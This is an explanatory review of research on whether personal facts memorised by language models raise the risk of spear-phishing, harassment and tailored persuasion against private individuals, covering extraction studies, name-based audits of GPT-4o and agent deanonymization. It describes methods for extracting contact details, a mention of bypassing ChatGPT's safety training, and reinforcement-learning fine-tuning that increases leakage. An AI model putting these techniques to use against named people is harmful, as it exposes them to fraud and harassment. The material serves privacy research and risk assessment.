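# Does what AI models know about private individuals raise the risk of targeted manipulation?

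## How a model comes to have facts about a person, and what "amplify" means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the web. Much of that text is about people, so a trained model can sometimes state facts about a named person without looking anything up. Regulators and privacy researchers worry about who might use these facts.

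The harms considered here are spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for one recipient), harassment, and persuasion tailored to its reader. Private individuals are people who are not public figures and about whom there is little on the web. A model can get details about them from sources other than its training, mainly by searching the web, so it is an open question how much the facts it retains from training add to the harm. Answering that question requires being clear about how the model comes to retain those facts and what "add" means.

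### From web text to weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a page for users, illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the model's predictions of the missing word are close to random. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time, and it repeats this over millions of sentences. The finished model contains no copies of the text.

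A model keeps some of the content of its training text. Training it to predict the word after "The capital of Norway is" adjusts its weights to make "Oslo" more likely, and the same happens with the name after "The treasurer of the village choir is". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wrote in its opinion on AI models that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that people may be able to extract it. EU law defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's answers may include details of people whose information appears many times on the public internet.

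Repetition strongly affects whether a model learns a fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer. Larger models memorise more, and after fewer repetitions, according to the studies that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews. Memorisation here means retaining specific training text or facts in a form the model can reproduce. Variety also helps. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), small models trained repeatedly on one sentence often gave answers that were roughly right but failed strict marking, and their lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict scores. Training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. A model would therefore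 probably gain less usable knowledge about a person from ten copies of one staff listing than from ten different articles.

All this suggests, but does not guarantee, that a model will hold little information about someone who appears on three web pages. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training and found that a model learned about 8% of those that appeared one to ten times in a given stretch, while it forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

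A model can also hold a fact without being able to produce it on request. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it inside its original passage, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning step by step. Such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not state directly. The best models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them far less often. Training data covers Wikipedia much better than a bookkeeper's staff page, so the 95% figure does not carry over to private individuals. The gap between encoding and recall may well carry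 over, in which case a chatbot's answer to a direct question will understate what its weights contain.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines a personal fact as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, and Paris. A model has learned the link if it scores the true value above false alternatives, after correcting for how likely that value would be for anyone and for people with similar names. Across 200 people and 15 models, the number of learned links rose with the person's web presence and with model size.

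### Four routes to the same fact

Hanna Brandt, an invented person, keeps the books for a veterinary practice in a town of 20,000 and is treasurer of the local choir. Her name is on the practice's staff page and has appeared twice in the choir's newsletter. She also posts on a gardening forum under a pseudonym.

Suppose a fraudster asks a model with no web access who she is. If one of those pages left a trace in the weights, the answer may be that she works for a vet. More likely, the answer will be "I don't know" or something made up. Staufer notes that models may produce false details when they have little context to distinguish one person from another. The fraudster cannot tell a memorized fact from an invented one without checking elsewhere.

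With search, the same model fetches pages while it answers, which is called retrieval. A model that uses search and other tools over several steps is called an agent. An agent would find the staff page and the newsletter within a minute or so and could infer from them that Hanna handles money in two places. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that ChatGPT's "deep research" feature found the name of one person's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

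The fraudster may also supply the facts himself by pasting in a leaked client list or an old email from the practice. The model then doesn't have to recall or search for them. Former partners and colleagues can do this from the start because they already know a good deal about the target.

Attribute inference means guessing a fact about someone from indirect clues. Hanna's forum posts never give her name or job, but she mentions late frosts, a bus line and the misery of closing the accounts each month. A model could guess her region and occupation from these details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) cites AutoProfiler, an earlier system of four cooperating agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. Many studies of attribute inference give the model tidy text chosen because it contains clues, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025),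 a survey of these risks, predicts that performance will fall on ordinary, noisy posts. AutoProfiler, however, worked from raw activity.

### Where personal facts enter an attack

*Beyond Data Privacy* divides social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, into investigation, planning, contact and execution. A slightly finer division is more useful here, in which the attacker chooses a target, gathers facts, writes a message, delivers it and gets a response. Personal facts affect each step differently, so a single verdict on the whole attack can mislead. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) also assesses the added risk step by step, for AI-assisted attacks in general.

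Choosing a target means narrowing a large pool to a few promising people. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate phase from writing the messages. A thief wants someone who can make payments, and Hanna's job makes her a candidate. A model's weights are a poor tool for finding such people, and a web search for staff pages works better. The thief starts with a fact and wants a name, and Calderon and colleagues found that models have particular trouble with such reverse questions.

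Gathering facts is the step at which all four routes compete, and at which one can most easily replace another.

There is direct evidence that personal details make manipulative messages more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for their workplace, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote phishing emails to each of them at four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to the coworker and the project. Each added level raised the email's convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that the participant would choose to open the link by 28%. The odds therefore roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Participants knew that the emails were fake, so the study measured stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

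In their written comments, participants said that details fitting the recipient's work made a message more credible, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. Participants had supplied the facts about themselves, so the model had good information to start with. A model with incomplete or unreliable recall of facts about Hanna would make more of these mistakes.

Delivering a message depends mostly on technical matters such as spam filters, but the attacker also needs one personal fact, the target's address. In a phishing attack this is an email address, which staff pages often list. In harassment it may be a home address, which is dangerous in itself, whatever is in the message. Getting a response can take a longer exchange in which the attacker must answer the target's doubts, and one or two more details about her colleagues could help with that.

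The same steps apply to tailored persuasion, with small changes. The desired response is a change of opinion, and the message may arrive in a chat that the target started.

### Amplification as a difference

To say that knowledge in the weights amplifies a harm is to compare two attackers. Both have web search and the same time and money. One has an ordinary model, and the other has a model that differs only in lacking any facts about the target. Amplification is the first attacker's success rate minus the second's:

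amplification = success (search, facts in the weights) − success (search, facts removed)

The idea comes from work on marginal risk, the extra risk that a technology brings beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied it to models whose weights anyone can download. They asked how much risk such models add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search, given existing defences. They judged the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven published misuse studies they examined, including the one on spear-phishing. The comparison here is narrower because it holds the model's writing ability fixed and varies only what the model retains about one person.

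An experiment to measure amplification would randomly assign targets to four groups, one for each combination of whether the model has facts about the target in its weights and whether it can use search. The success rate could be the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. The figures below are invented.

| | Facts about the target removed | Facts about the target in the weights |
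|---|---|---|
| No search | 10% | 14% |
| Search | 24% | 25% |

The facts raise the click rate by 4 points in the top row and by 1 point in the bottom row. The amplification is the 1-point increase, because real attackers have search. Running only the top row would overstate it fourfold. When the attacker's model lacks the facts, search raises the click rate by 14 points, replacing most of what the weights would have supplied.

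In the bottom row, the remembered facts could instead be more useful with search than without it. A model might remember a page that its owner has since deleted and that search can no longer find, or the agent might use a remembered name to decide what to search for.

Small effects are hard to detect in such an experiment. With 1,000 recipients in each group, the margin of error on the 1-point difference would be nearly 4 points either way, and a reliable test would need about 29,000 recipients per group. The experiment also starts from a fixed list of targets, so it cannot measure any help the weights give in choosing them.

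*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) comes closest to this test, but it measures identification rather than phishing. Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews around real people, removed the names, and asked models to identify the speakers. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15–28% of the speakers without search. With search, the five best set-ups identified 47–48%.

The two often worked together. In about 22% of all interviews, Kimi K3, one of the strongest models tested, put the right name into a query before any search result could have supplied it, and went on to answer correctly. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, the model still got 81% of them right. In another 19% of interviews, the name appeared in the search results first, and without search the model got only a quarter of those right.

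So memory contributed substantially to close to half of Kimi K3's successes. This does not establish amplification, because Wen and Li had no model with the facts removed for comparison, and search alone would probably have found some of the people the model already remembered. Journalists and filmmakers were the largest groups among their subjects. The subjects had also identified themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, which gave a model far more to remember about them than about Hanna Brandt.

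### Three views of what deserves attention

Some people consider personal facts in a model's weights a harm in themselves, even if nobody uses them in an attack. The legal basis for this view is the EU right to have one's personal data erased. Staufer, who develops methods for finding what a model holds about a given person, points out that a search engine can comply by deleting an entry from its index, but a model has no entry to delete because what it has learned is spread across its parameters. The EDPB gives this view some support. It says that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, and it wants regulators to decide case by case. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark disagree, arguing that language models store statistical relations between pieces of text and no personal data. OpenAI describes its models as built to learn about the world,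 "not about private individuals". People who take the first view would still object if amplification were zero, because they object to the model holding the data.

Mireshghallah and Li think memorisation gets too much attention. They call the word-for-word reproduction of pre-training text an "overrated" threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, though they take memorisation from later training on smaller datasets seriously. They sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 by the kind of incident each addresses. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4%, exposure of users' chats through the provider for 43.6%, attribute inference for 5.8%, leaks through agents and other systems that handle users' data for 2.0%, and the aggregation of scattered public facts for 0.2%. These figures measure attention, not harm, so their claim that the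 neglected areas are more dangerous rests on the cases they describe, such as the pet cat.

That looks right, though incomplete, for most private individuals. A model can also name a person without reproducing a sentence about them, and *AgentDoxx*, which Li co-wrote a year later, shows that this looser kind of memory can matter a good deal for people with some public presence.

The third view is that personalisation, fitting a message to facts about its recipient, adds little to persuasion wherever the facts come from. The evidence comes mainly from experiments on political opinion, where the measured gains are small. If the view held for every harm, amplification would be close to zero regardless of what search can find. But it applies only to writing the message. A stalker who wants an address doesn't need a persuasive message, and a thief targeting a bookkeeper gains from knowing who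 the bookkeeper is, even if the email is generic.

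## What extraction studies recover from trained models

Extraction means getting a model to output training data that it has memorised. Researchers most often try to extract contact details, because a program can check them character by character. The experiments leave little doubt that models can leak real people's contact details, but it is much less certain that someone who starts with a name can get that person's details.

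### What counts as memorised

The usual test is verbatim completion. Researchers take a training document that contains, say, a phone number, cut the text just before the number, and have the model continue from there. If the model produces the exact number, they count it as memorised. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token (a word or part of one), so each passage gets a single answer. Others use sampling, which draws several continuations at random according to the model's probabilities.

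To reproduce a string, the model has to get every token right. The probability that it produces a string s of n tokens after the text p is a product:

P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × ... × P(sₙ | p, s₁ ... sₙ₋₁)

A model that gives each correct digit of a ten-digit number a 90% probability will produce the whole number about 35% of the time. A number with a 5% chance of appearing per attempt has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. But an attacker would then have up to 32 different numbers and would have to work out which one was real.

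The number of training documents that contain a string also matters. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, use a definition from 2021: a model has k-eidetically memorised a string if someone can extract the string from it and the string appears in at most k training documents. Low values of k are worrying. Thousands of pages may contain a national helpline number, so a model does little harm by reproducing it. If a model reproduces Hanna Brandt's mobile number, which appeared in only one training document, a choir newsletter, the memorisation is 1-eidetic.

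Even then, the model may not connect the number with Hanna. It might complete the newsletter's contact line correctly and still fail when given only her name. Huang, Shao and Chang drew this distinction in 2022, between memorising a string in its context and associating it with a person. They found that models could leak personal data through context but were weaker at association, according to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*

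In untargeted extraction, the attacker collects any personal data the model outputs, whoever it belongs to. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) defines targeted extraction as starting with an identifier, such as a name, and having to recover that person's data. Al Sahili and colleagues use "targeted" differently, for attacks in which the attacker already has the exact text that came before the secret. A fraudster rarely has that text, and one who does probably also has the page it came from and can read the secret there.

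### Early extractions

In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted personal information, word for word, from OpenAI's GPT-2. They had the model generate a large volume of text, then picked out the passages it had probably memorised using membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Such leakage had seemed unlikely because researchers at first linked it to overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers, and large language models generalise well. In 2023, as Al Sahili and colleagues recount, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and found a way around ChatGPT's safety training.

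In work on personal data, Kim and colleagues showed in 2023 that carefully designed prompts could make models disclose significantly more about a person. Further studies found that leakage grew with repetition and model size.

Some counts of leaked data are hard to interpret because they include email addresses that the model invented. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) repeated a test in which Zeng and colleagues had reported 245 email addresses from 5,000 prompts to GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model. The repeat produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 matched addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. These are about half a million emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company, that a federal regulator published during an investigation. The number of real addresses may be higher,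 because the check did not cover the rest of the Pile, the large open dataset used to train GPT-Neo.

### Repetition, size and context

The Enron emails also show how strongly repetition matters. Makhlouf and colleagues collected 315,000 outputs from seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They compared how often each real address occurs in the Pile with whether any model had produced it.

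| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Phone numbers followed the same pattern, rising from 1.4% for those that occur once to 26.3% for those that occur at least 46 times.

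Addresses that occur often might also be easier to memorise for some other reason. To control for this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025, *Hubble*) wrote biographies of invented people, randomly assigned each one between 0 and 256 copies, and mixed the copies into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised more of the biographies that had more copies.

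Each copy of a string in the training data makes the model slightly more likely to reproduce it, while training on other text gradually undoes the effect. When Wei and colleagues placed all the copies in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. It retained more when they placed all the copies in the last quarter than when they spread them throughout training.

Larger models can memorise more details that no general rule predicts. In Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters produced 6 real addresses per 5,000 prompts, and one about nine times larger produced 263. More training data reduces memorisation. With the same number of copies of a text, Wei and colleagues' larger model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion.

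Longer context helps because it narrows which document the model could be continuing. Millions of pages contain the words "email me at", but perhaps only one contains the fifty words that precede Hanna's number. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages that each occur once in the Pile. With the best settings, the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly for about half of the passages. This is far above the 0.2% in the table, partly because the model had the exact preceding text. The passages also come from a benchmark for comparing extraction methods, not a random sample of text that occurs once.

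### Counts of leaked contact details

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers. They checked 1,750 candidates by hand, kept the 483 that were genuine, and prompted six Pythia models with up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each one. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

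The overall rate averages over types of information that the models reproduced at very different rates. The largest model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only 3–5% of the phone numbers. It was about five times as likely to get a phone number's area code right as the whole number. An area code alone shows roughly where someone lives or once lived.

A model may also produce a very common address in almost any context, which reveals nothing about the document being tested. *Leak It* (2026) controlled for this. For each of 500 documents from the Pile, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of the text before an email address or phone number, then repeated the test with text from elsewhere. They counted a leak only if the model produced the identifier after the original text but not after the other text. Pythia-6.9B leaked the identifier in 83 documents,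 or 16.6%. For email addresses alone, the control lowered the rate from 26.7% to 21.3%, so about a fifth of the apparent leaks were addresses the model would have produced anyway.

Both studies prompted models with real training text, but a model can leak personal data without it. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, only blank email headers. Over three runs of 5,000 prompts, it produced an average of 374 real Enron addresses per run. Prompting with the opening words of real training emails raised this only to 413, but it raised the number of real phone numbers from 76 to 180.

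This leak is serious for Enron's former employees as a group, but it is of little use to someone looking for one of them. The 374 addresses made up 7.5% of the address-like strings in the output, and the attacker cannot choose whose addresses appear. A spammer who wants any working address could use the list, although there are easier ways to get one.

### Hints in the prompt

Someone who knows that Hanna Brandt works at a certain practice can guess that her address is hanna.brandt@ followed by the practice's domain. So can a model that has never seen the address. Luo and colleagues argue that many reported leaks are guesses of this kind. They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on names, email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. For each item, they measured how much of the answer was already visible in the prompt, using the longest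 run of characters that the two have in common:

overlap = length of the longest shared run ÷ length of the answer

The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the preceding 100 tokens. Overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When Luo and colleagues counted only items with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers came just after a nearly identical number, such as a fax line that differed by a digit or two. With strong hints, the models also correctly produced details from pages outside their training data, which they could not have memorised.

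The low-overlap filter excludes email addresses that consist mainly of the person's name, as many do, even if the model memorised them. This matters less when measuring what the weights add to an attack, because an attacker can guess such an address without a model. It matters more when the model also supplies the employer's domain, which the attacker may not have known.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) provides terms that clarify the disagreement. Let p₁ be the probability that a trained model outputs a given string, and p₀ the probability that it would do so from general patterns alone. Extraction tests measure p₁. Suppose p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 55% for an address made of Hanna's name, while p₁ is 15% and p₀ is practically zero for an address of random letters and digits. The model outputs the first address four times as often, but memorisation adds 5 percentage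 points to the probability of the first and about 15 to that of the second.

Liu and colleagues still want providers to limit p₁ itself, because a model that outputs protected text can do harm even if the text is easy to predict. They propose measuring how many queries an attack takes. A service meets their standard, (l, b)-inextractability, if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected sequence of l tokens, which is about a million queries when b = 20. For the harms considered here, the gap between p₁ and p₀ is more informative, because it corresponds to what the attacker gains from the model's memory.

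The control in *Leak It* removes addresses that a model produces everywhere, but not addresses that it guesses from a name in the preceding text, so the 16.6% may include some guesses. Most are probably not guesses, because 19 of the 83 leaks were phone numbers. Names don't help a model predict phone numbers, although a similar number nearby might.

### Starting from a name

*Hubble* compares attackers who know different amounts about the same people. When the attacker could supply the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset identified the missing detail almost every time, even if the biography had appeared only 16 times in the training data. In some of these tests, the model only had to choose from a list of candidates, which is easier than producing the answer. Accuracy was significantly lower when the attacker had only the name. For example, the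 models could complete a long identification number when given the part of the biography that precedes it, but could not produce the number from the name alone.

Email addresses were an exception because the models reproduced them accurately in every type of test, which raises a concern about phishing. When Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with paraphrases, the larger model became better at answering from the name alone, at least for biographies with many copies.

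Luo and colleagues found very little association between people and their contact details in their models. Given a name and sometimes one other contact detail, the models produced the right email address in at most 0.06% of attempts and the right phone number in less than 0.01%. Around 80% of the correct email addresses were at Gmail, and most of them closely matched the person's name. The few correct phone numbers appeared when the researchers had supplied an email address that contained the digits.

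An attacker might also know roughly what a page said but not its exact words. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested how much the exact wording and language matter in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They gave seven models the 200 tokens that came before each of 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers in English web passages, using the original text, a translation or a paraphrase.

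The multilingual model Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 328 email addresses from the original English passages and 227 from Spanish translations. GPT-J, which trained mainly on English, fell from 726 to 108. Paraphrasing in English cut the number of leaked email addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third of the original, and paraphrasing in another language cut it to about a tenth. For the multilingual models, paraphrasing therefore reduced leaks more than translation did. Even the paraphrases kept a passage's topic and general meaning, which gave the models far more information than a name alone. Some of the remaining leaks could be guesses, because the researchers did not filter out passages that hinted at the answer.

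### How later training changes what comes out

After a model has learned from web text, developers train it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason better. This further training can hide memorised data without removing it. Using the Enron emails, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) showed in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* that it can also make the data easier to extract.

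They avoided two of the weaknesses described above by starting from names and discarding email addresses that followed a standard pattern, such as firstname.surname. This left a test set of 200 people whose addresses are hard to guess. They counted an address as recovered if the model produced it within ten attempts. Before any extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, recovered 31 of the 200.

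Zhang and Mireshghallah then trained the model on 1,052 obscure factual questions, such as the birthdays of little-known people, with answers from Wikipedia and no email addresses. They used reinforcement learning: the model answered each question several times, and a program gave each answer a score r of 1 if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. Training made an answer more likely or less likely according to how it compared with the others in its group:

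advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Afterwards the model produced 74 of the 200 addresses. Two smaller models also produced more addresses than before, with Qwen3.5-397B going from 10 to 27 and Qwen3-8B from 1 to 10.

The training could not have taught the models these addresses. More likely, practice at recalling obscure facts made other stored facts easier to recall. This fits the gap Calderon and colleagues found between what models encode and what they can recall. DeepSeek-V3.1 was tested without step-by-step reasoning, so its recall could be higher with reasoning switched on.

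The gains could also have come from the models becoming more willing to guess, since training scored a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". Zhang and Mireshghallah tested for this by asking about 100 invented employees. No model produced any of the made-up addresses, but this is weak evidence because the addresses consisted of name fragments and arbitrary numbers, which even a model that guessed freely would almost never have hit. A better test asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to list any Enron addresses it knew. It listed 83 real ones after training, up from 50 before, and the proportion that were real stayed at 82%. The reported results come from the point in training when recall peaked, which exaggerates the gains somewhat. That could matter for a rise from 1 to 10, but it hardly explains one from 31 to 74.

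DeepSeek-V3.1 refused as often after the training as before, and the models' scores on a short general-knowledge test did not drop much. A developer who checked only refusals and general ability would therefore miss the change. An attacker with no personal data could also do this training on a model with downloadable weights.

*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented biographies and then taught them to chat. The models that had memorised the biographies better did not necessarily leak more in conversation.

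### Large models and people with few mentions

Little of this evidence concerns people like Hanna. Enron's employees were mostly private individuals, but their email addresses recur in headers, signatures and quoted replies. Of the Enron addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues looked up, only about 2% occur once in the Pile. Zhang and Mireshghallah's result of 31 out of 200 is the best available evidence that a very large model can go from a name to an address that is hard to guess. But it comes from one of the best-known email collections.

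Models recovered about 0.3% of the addresses that occur two or three times (see the table above), which is the most relevant result for people with few mentions. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters, and nobody asked them about particular people. Leading models today are far larger and have had much more reinforcement learning, both of which should increase recall, but they have also trained on far more text, which dilutes each mention. The net effect is unknown, and outsiders cannot easily measure it because most developers do not disclose their training data. Without that data, researchers cannot count how often a person appears or tell a memorised address from a lucky guess.

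An attacker has the same difficulty. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, membership inference was barely better than chance at telling whether a model had trained on a passage containing an email address. Al Sahili and colleagues found that using membership inference to pick the right continuation from a list worked only slightly better than choosing the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Large models may invent less, which would reduce the problem. About four in five of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, although the check did not cover whether the model had matched them to the right people.

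A model trained on Hanna's three pages would therefore probably not give her exact phone number or email address in response to her name, unless the email address was easy to guess. Exact-match tests may understate how much it could reveal about her job, because "keeps the books for a vet" can be worded in many ways and doesn't require reproducing exact digits. Audits that test models with questions about named people measure this looser kind of recall more directly.

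## What models say about named ordinary people

Audits of named people look for facts in any wording rather than exact strings. Staufer audited open models this way by measuring probabilities. Staufer and a colleague later audited GPT-4o with 303 ordinary people. GPT-4o was usually right about their sex and native language and nearly always wrong about their jobs and birthdays. A right answer doesn't prove that the model holds any information about the person, because it can often guess from the name.

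### Ranking the truth against false alternatives

Staufer's method, WikiMem, takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. WikiMem covers 243 properties of people, from occupation to blood type. For each property, it has a plain sentence (such as "Jane Doe's occupation is biologist"), ten paraphrases of that sentence, and 100 false values from other people's entries.

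A program puts the true value into a sentence, then each false value in turn, and calculates how improbable each version is for the model:

surprise = −log P(sentence)

As in extraction tests, P(sentence) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Staufer corrects for values that are common for everyone by repeating the calculation with "This person" in place of the name, and for hints in the name itself by repeating it with scrambled names such as "Jane Eod". With the weights that Staufer chose, the "This person" term cancels out, which leaves:

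score = average surprise with scrambled names − surprise with the real name

For that sentence, the model counts as having learned the fact if the true value scores higher than all the false ones. This would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

In an example with invented numbers, "bookkeeper" has a surprise of 6.5 after Hanna Brandt's name and 8.5 on average after scrambled versions of it, so its score is 2. "Nurse" is a more common job, with a surprise of 4.2 after her name and 4.1 after the scrambled ones, so its score is −0.1. "Bookkeeper" scores higher, although a chatbot would be more likely to answer "nurse" if asked about her job. WikiMem can therefore detect associations too weak to show up in conversation.

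Staufer tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on five facts about each of 200 people, half with a high web presence and half with a low one. The facts were occupation, languages, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, ranked the correct answer first 38.8% of the time for people with a high web presence and 22.4% for those with a low one. Larger models did not always do better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 18.7% for the low-presence group, and Mistral-Small-24B had learned none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 people in that group.

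These rates are higher when a model answers consistently across the 11 phrasings. If success in any one phrasing is enough, Llama 3.1-8B's rate for well-known people exceeds 80% on every property. That is of limited use to an attacker, who wouldn't know which phrasing had produced the true answer. Unlike Hanna, even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, so the rates for private individuals are probably much lower.

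### Adapting the test to a chat interface

WikiMem needs the model's probability for a sentence that the tester supplies, but commercial chat interfaces usually give probabilities only for text the model itself writes, if they give any. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, avoided this problem by having the model repair each test sentence. Their tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), cuts the true value to its first two characters, as in "Hanna Brandt's occupation is bo", and tells the model to output only the corrected last word.

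The tool does this with up to five phrasings, then repeats each with 20 random letter pairs in place of the real one, for a total of about 105 queries for a fact with one true value. It discounts answers that the model would also give for an unnamed person and ranks the rest mainly by how often they appear. It also reports a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is high when the answers agree on one value.

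Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on eight models, using 100 celebrities and 100 invented names. Confidence was generally higher for the celebrities, but high confidence did not reliably mean that an answer was correct. GPT-4o's answers about celebrities' net worth had an average confidence of 0.85 but were right about 1% of the time. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. An attacker who assumed that consistent answers were accurate would often be wrong.

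### GPT-4o's answers about 303 EU residents

For the main audit, Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 adults in 19 EU countries through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 33, and 62% were men. Each participant entered their full name, chose three of 50 features and typed in the true answers. Only the first two characters of each answer left the browser. Participants then judged GPT-4o's top guess for each feature, and marked 45% of these guesses correct.

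The results behind that average vary very widely between features. The table compares the participants' results with GPT-4o's precision for celebrities, the share of its favoured values that were correct. The two measures are not identical but are close enough for a rough comparison.

| Feature | Correct for participants | Precision for celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 (94%) | 99% |
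| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 (84%) | 88% |
| Native language | 43 of 56 (77%) | 92% |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 (72%) | 92% |
| Hair colour | 31 of 43 (72%) | 79% |
| Place of birth | 15 of 39 (38%) | 70% |
| Residence | 7 of 24 (29%) | 46% |
| Spouse's name | 1 of 6 (17%) | 75% |
| Employer | 1 of 7 (14%) | 37% |
| Occupation | 2 of 30 (7%) | 61% |
| Date of birth | 2 of 44 (5%) | 83% |
| Medical condition | 0 of 9 | 29% |
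| Phone number | 0 of 4 | 16% |

The facts that would help an attacker most are among those GPT-4o got right least often. A fraudster posing as a colleague needs the target's employer and occupation, and a date of birth can help with identity checks. GPT-4o also did badly on relatives' names, which are common answers to security questions. It correctly named one of 10 mothers, none of 8 fathers and none of 10 siblings.

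Some of these samples are tiny. None of the 4 phone numbers was right, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of correct answers goes up to 60%, so this result is almost no evidence on its own. For medical conditions, the upper limit is about a third. The results for occupation and date of birth are firmer, with upper limits of about 22% and 15%.

The method may also understate how well GPT-4o can identify people's jobs. The repair task tends to cut multi-word answers to one word, which makes an employer such as "Harvard University" harder to get right. But GPT-4o did far better on celebrities' occupations in the same format, so the format cannot explain most of the gap between celebrities and ordinary people.

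GPT-4o's accuracy differs most between celebrities and participants on facts that a name doesn't reveal. Its accuracy on sex or gender is almost the same for both groups, but its accuracy on date of birth is 83% for celebrities and 5% for participants, as one would expect if it has memorized facts about celebrities and mostly guesses about everyone else.

### Knowing a person and guessing from a name

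Suppose a model knows a fact about a share k of people and guesses for the rest, with a success rate of g. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (accuracy − g) ÷ (1 − g)

GPT-4o, for example, gave the right blood type for 6 of 15 participants, or 40%. About 40% of Europeans have type A blood, so someone who answered "A" for every participant would also get about six right on average. Putting 40% into the formula for both accuracy and g gives k = 0. The result is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o knew anyone's blood type, even though the two-character hint could be the whole answer, as with "A+".

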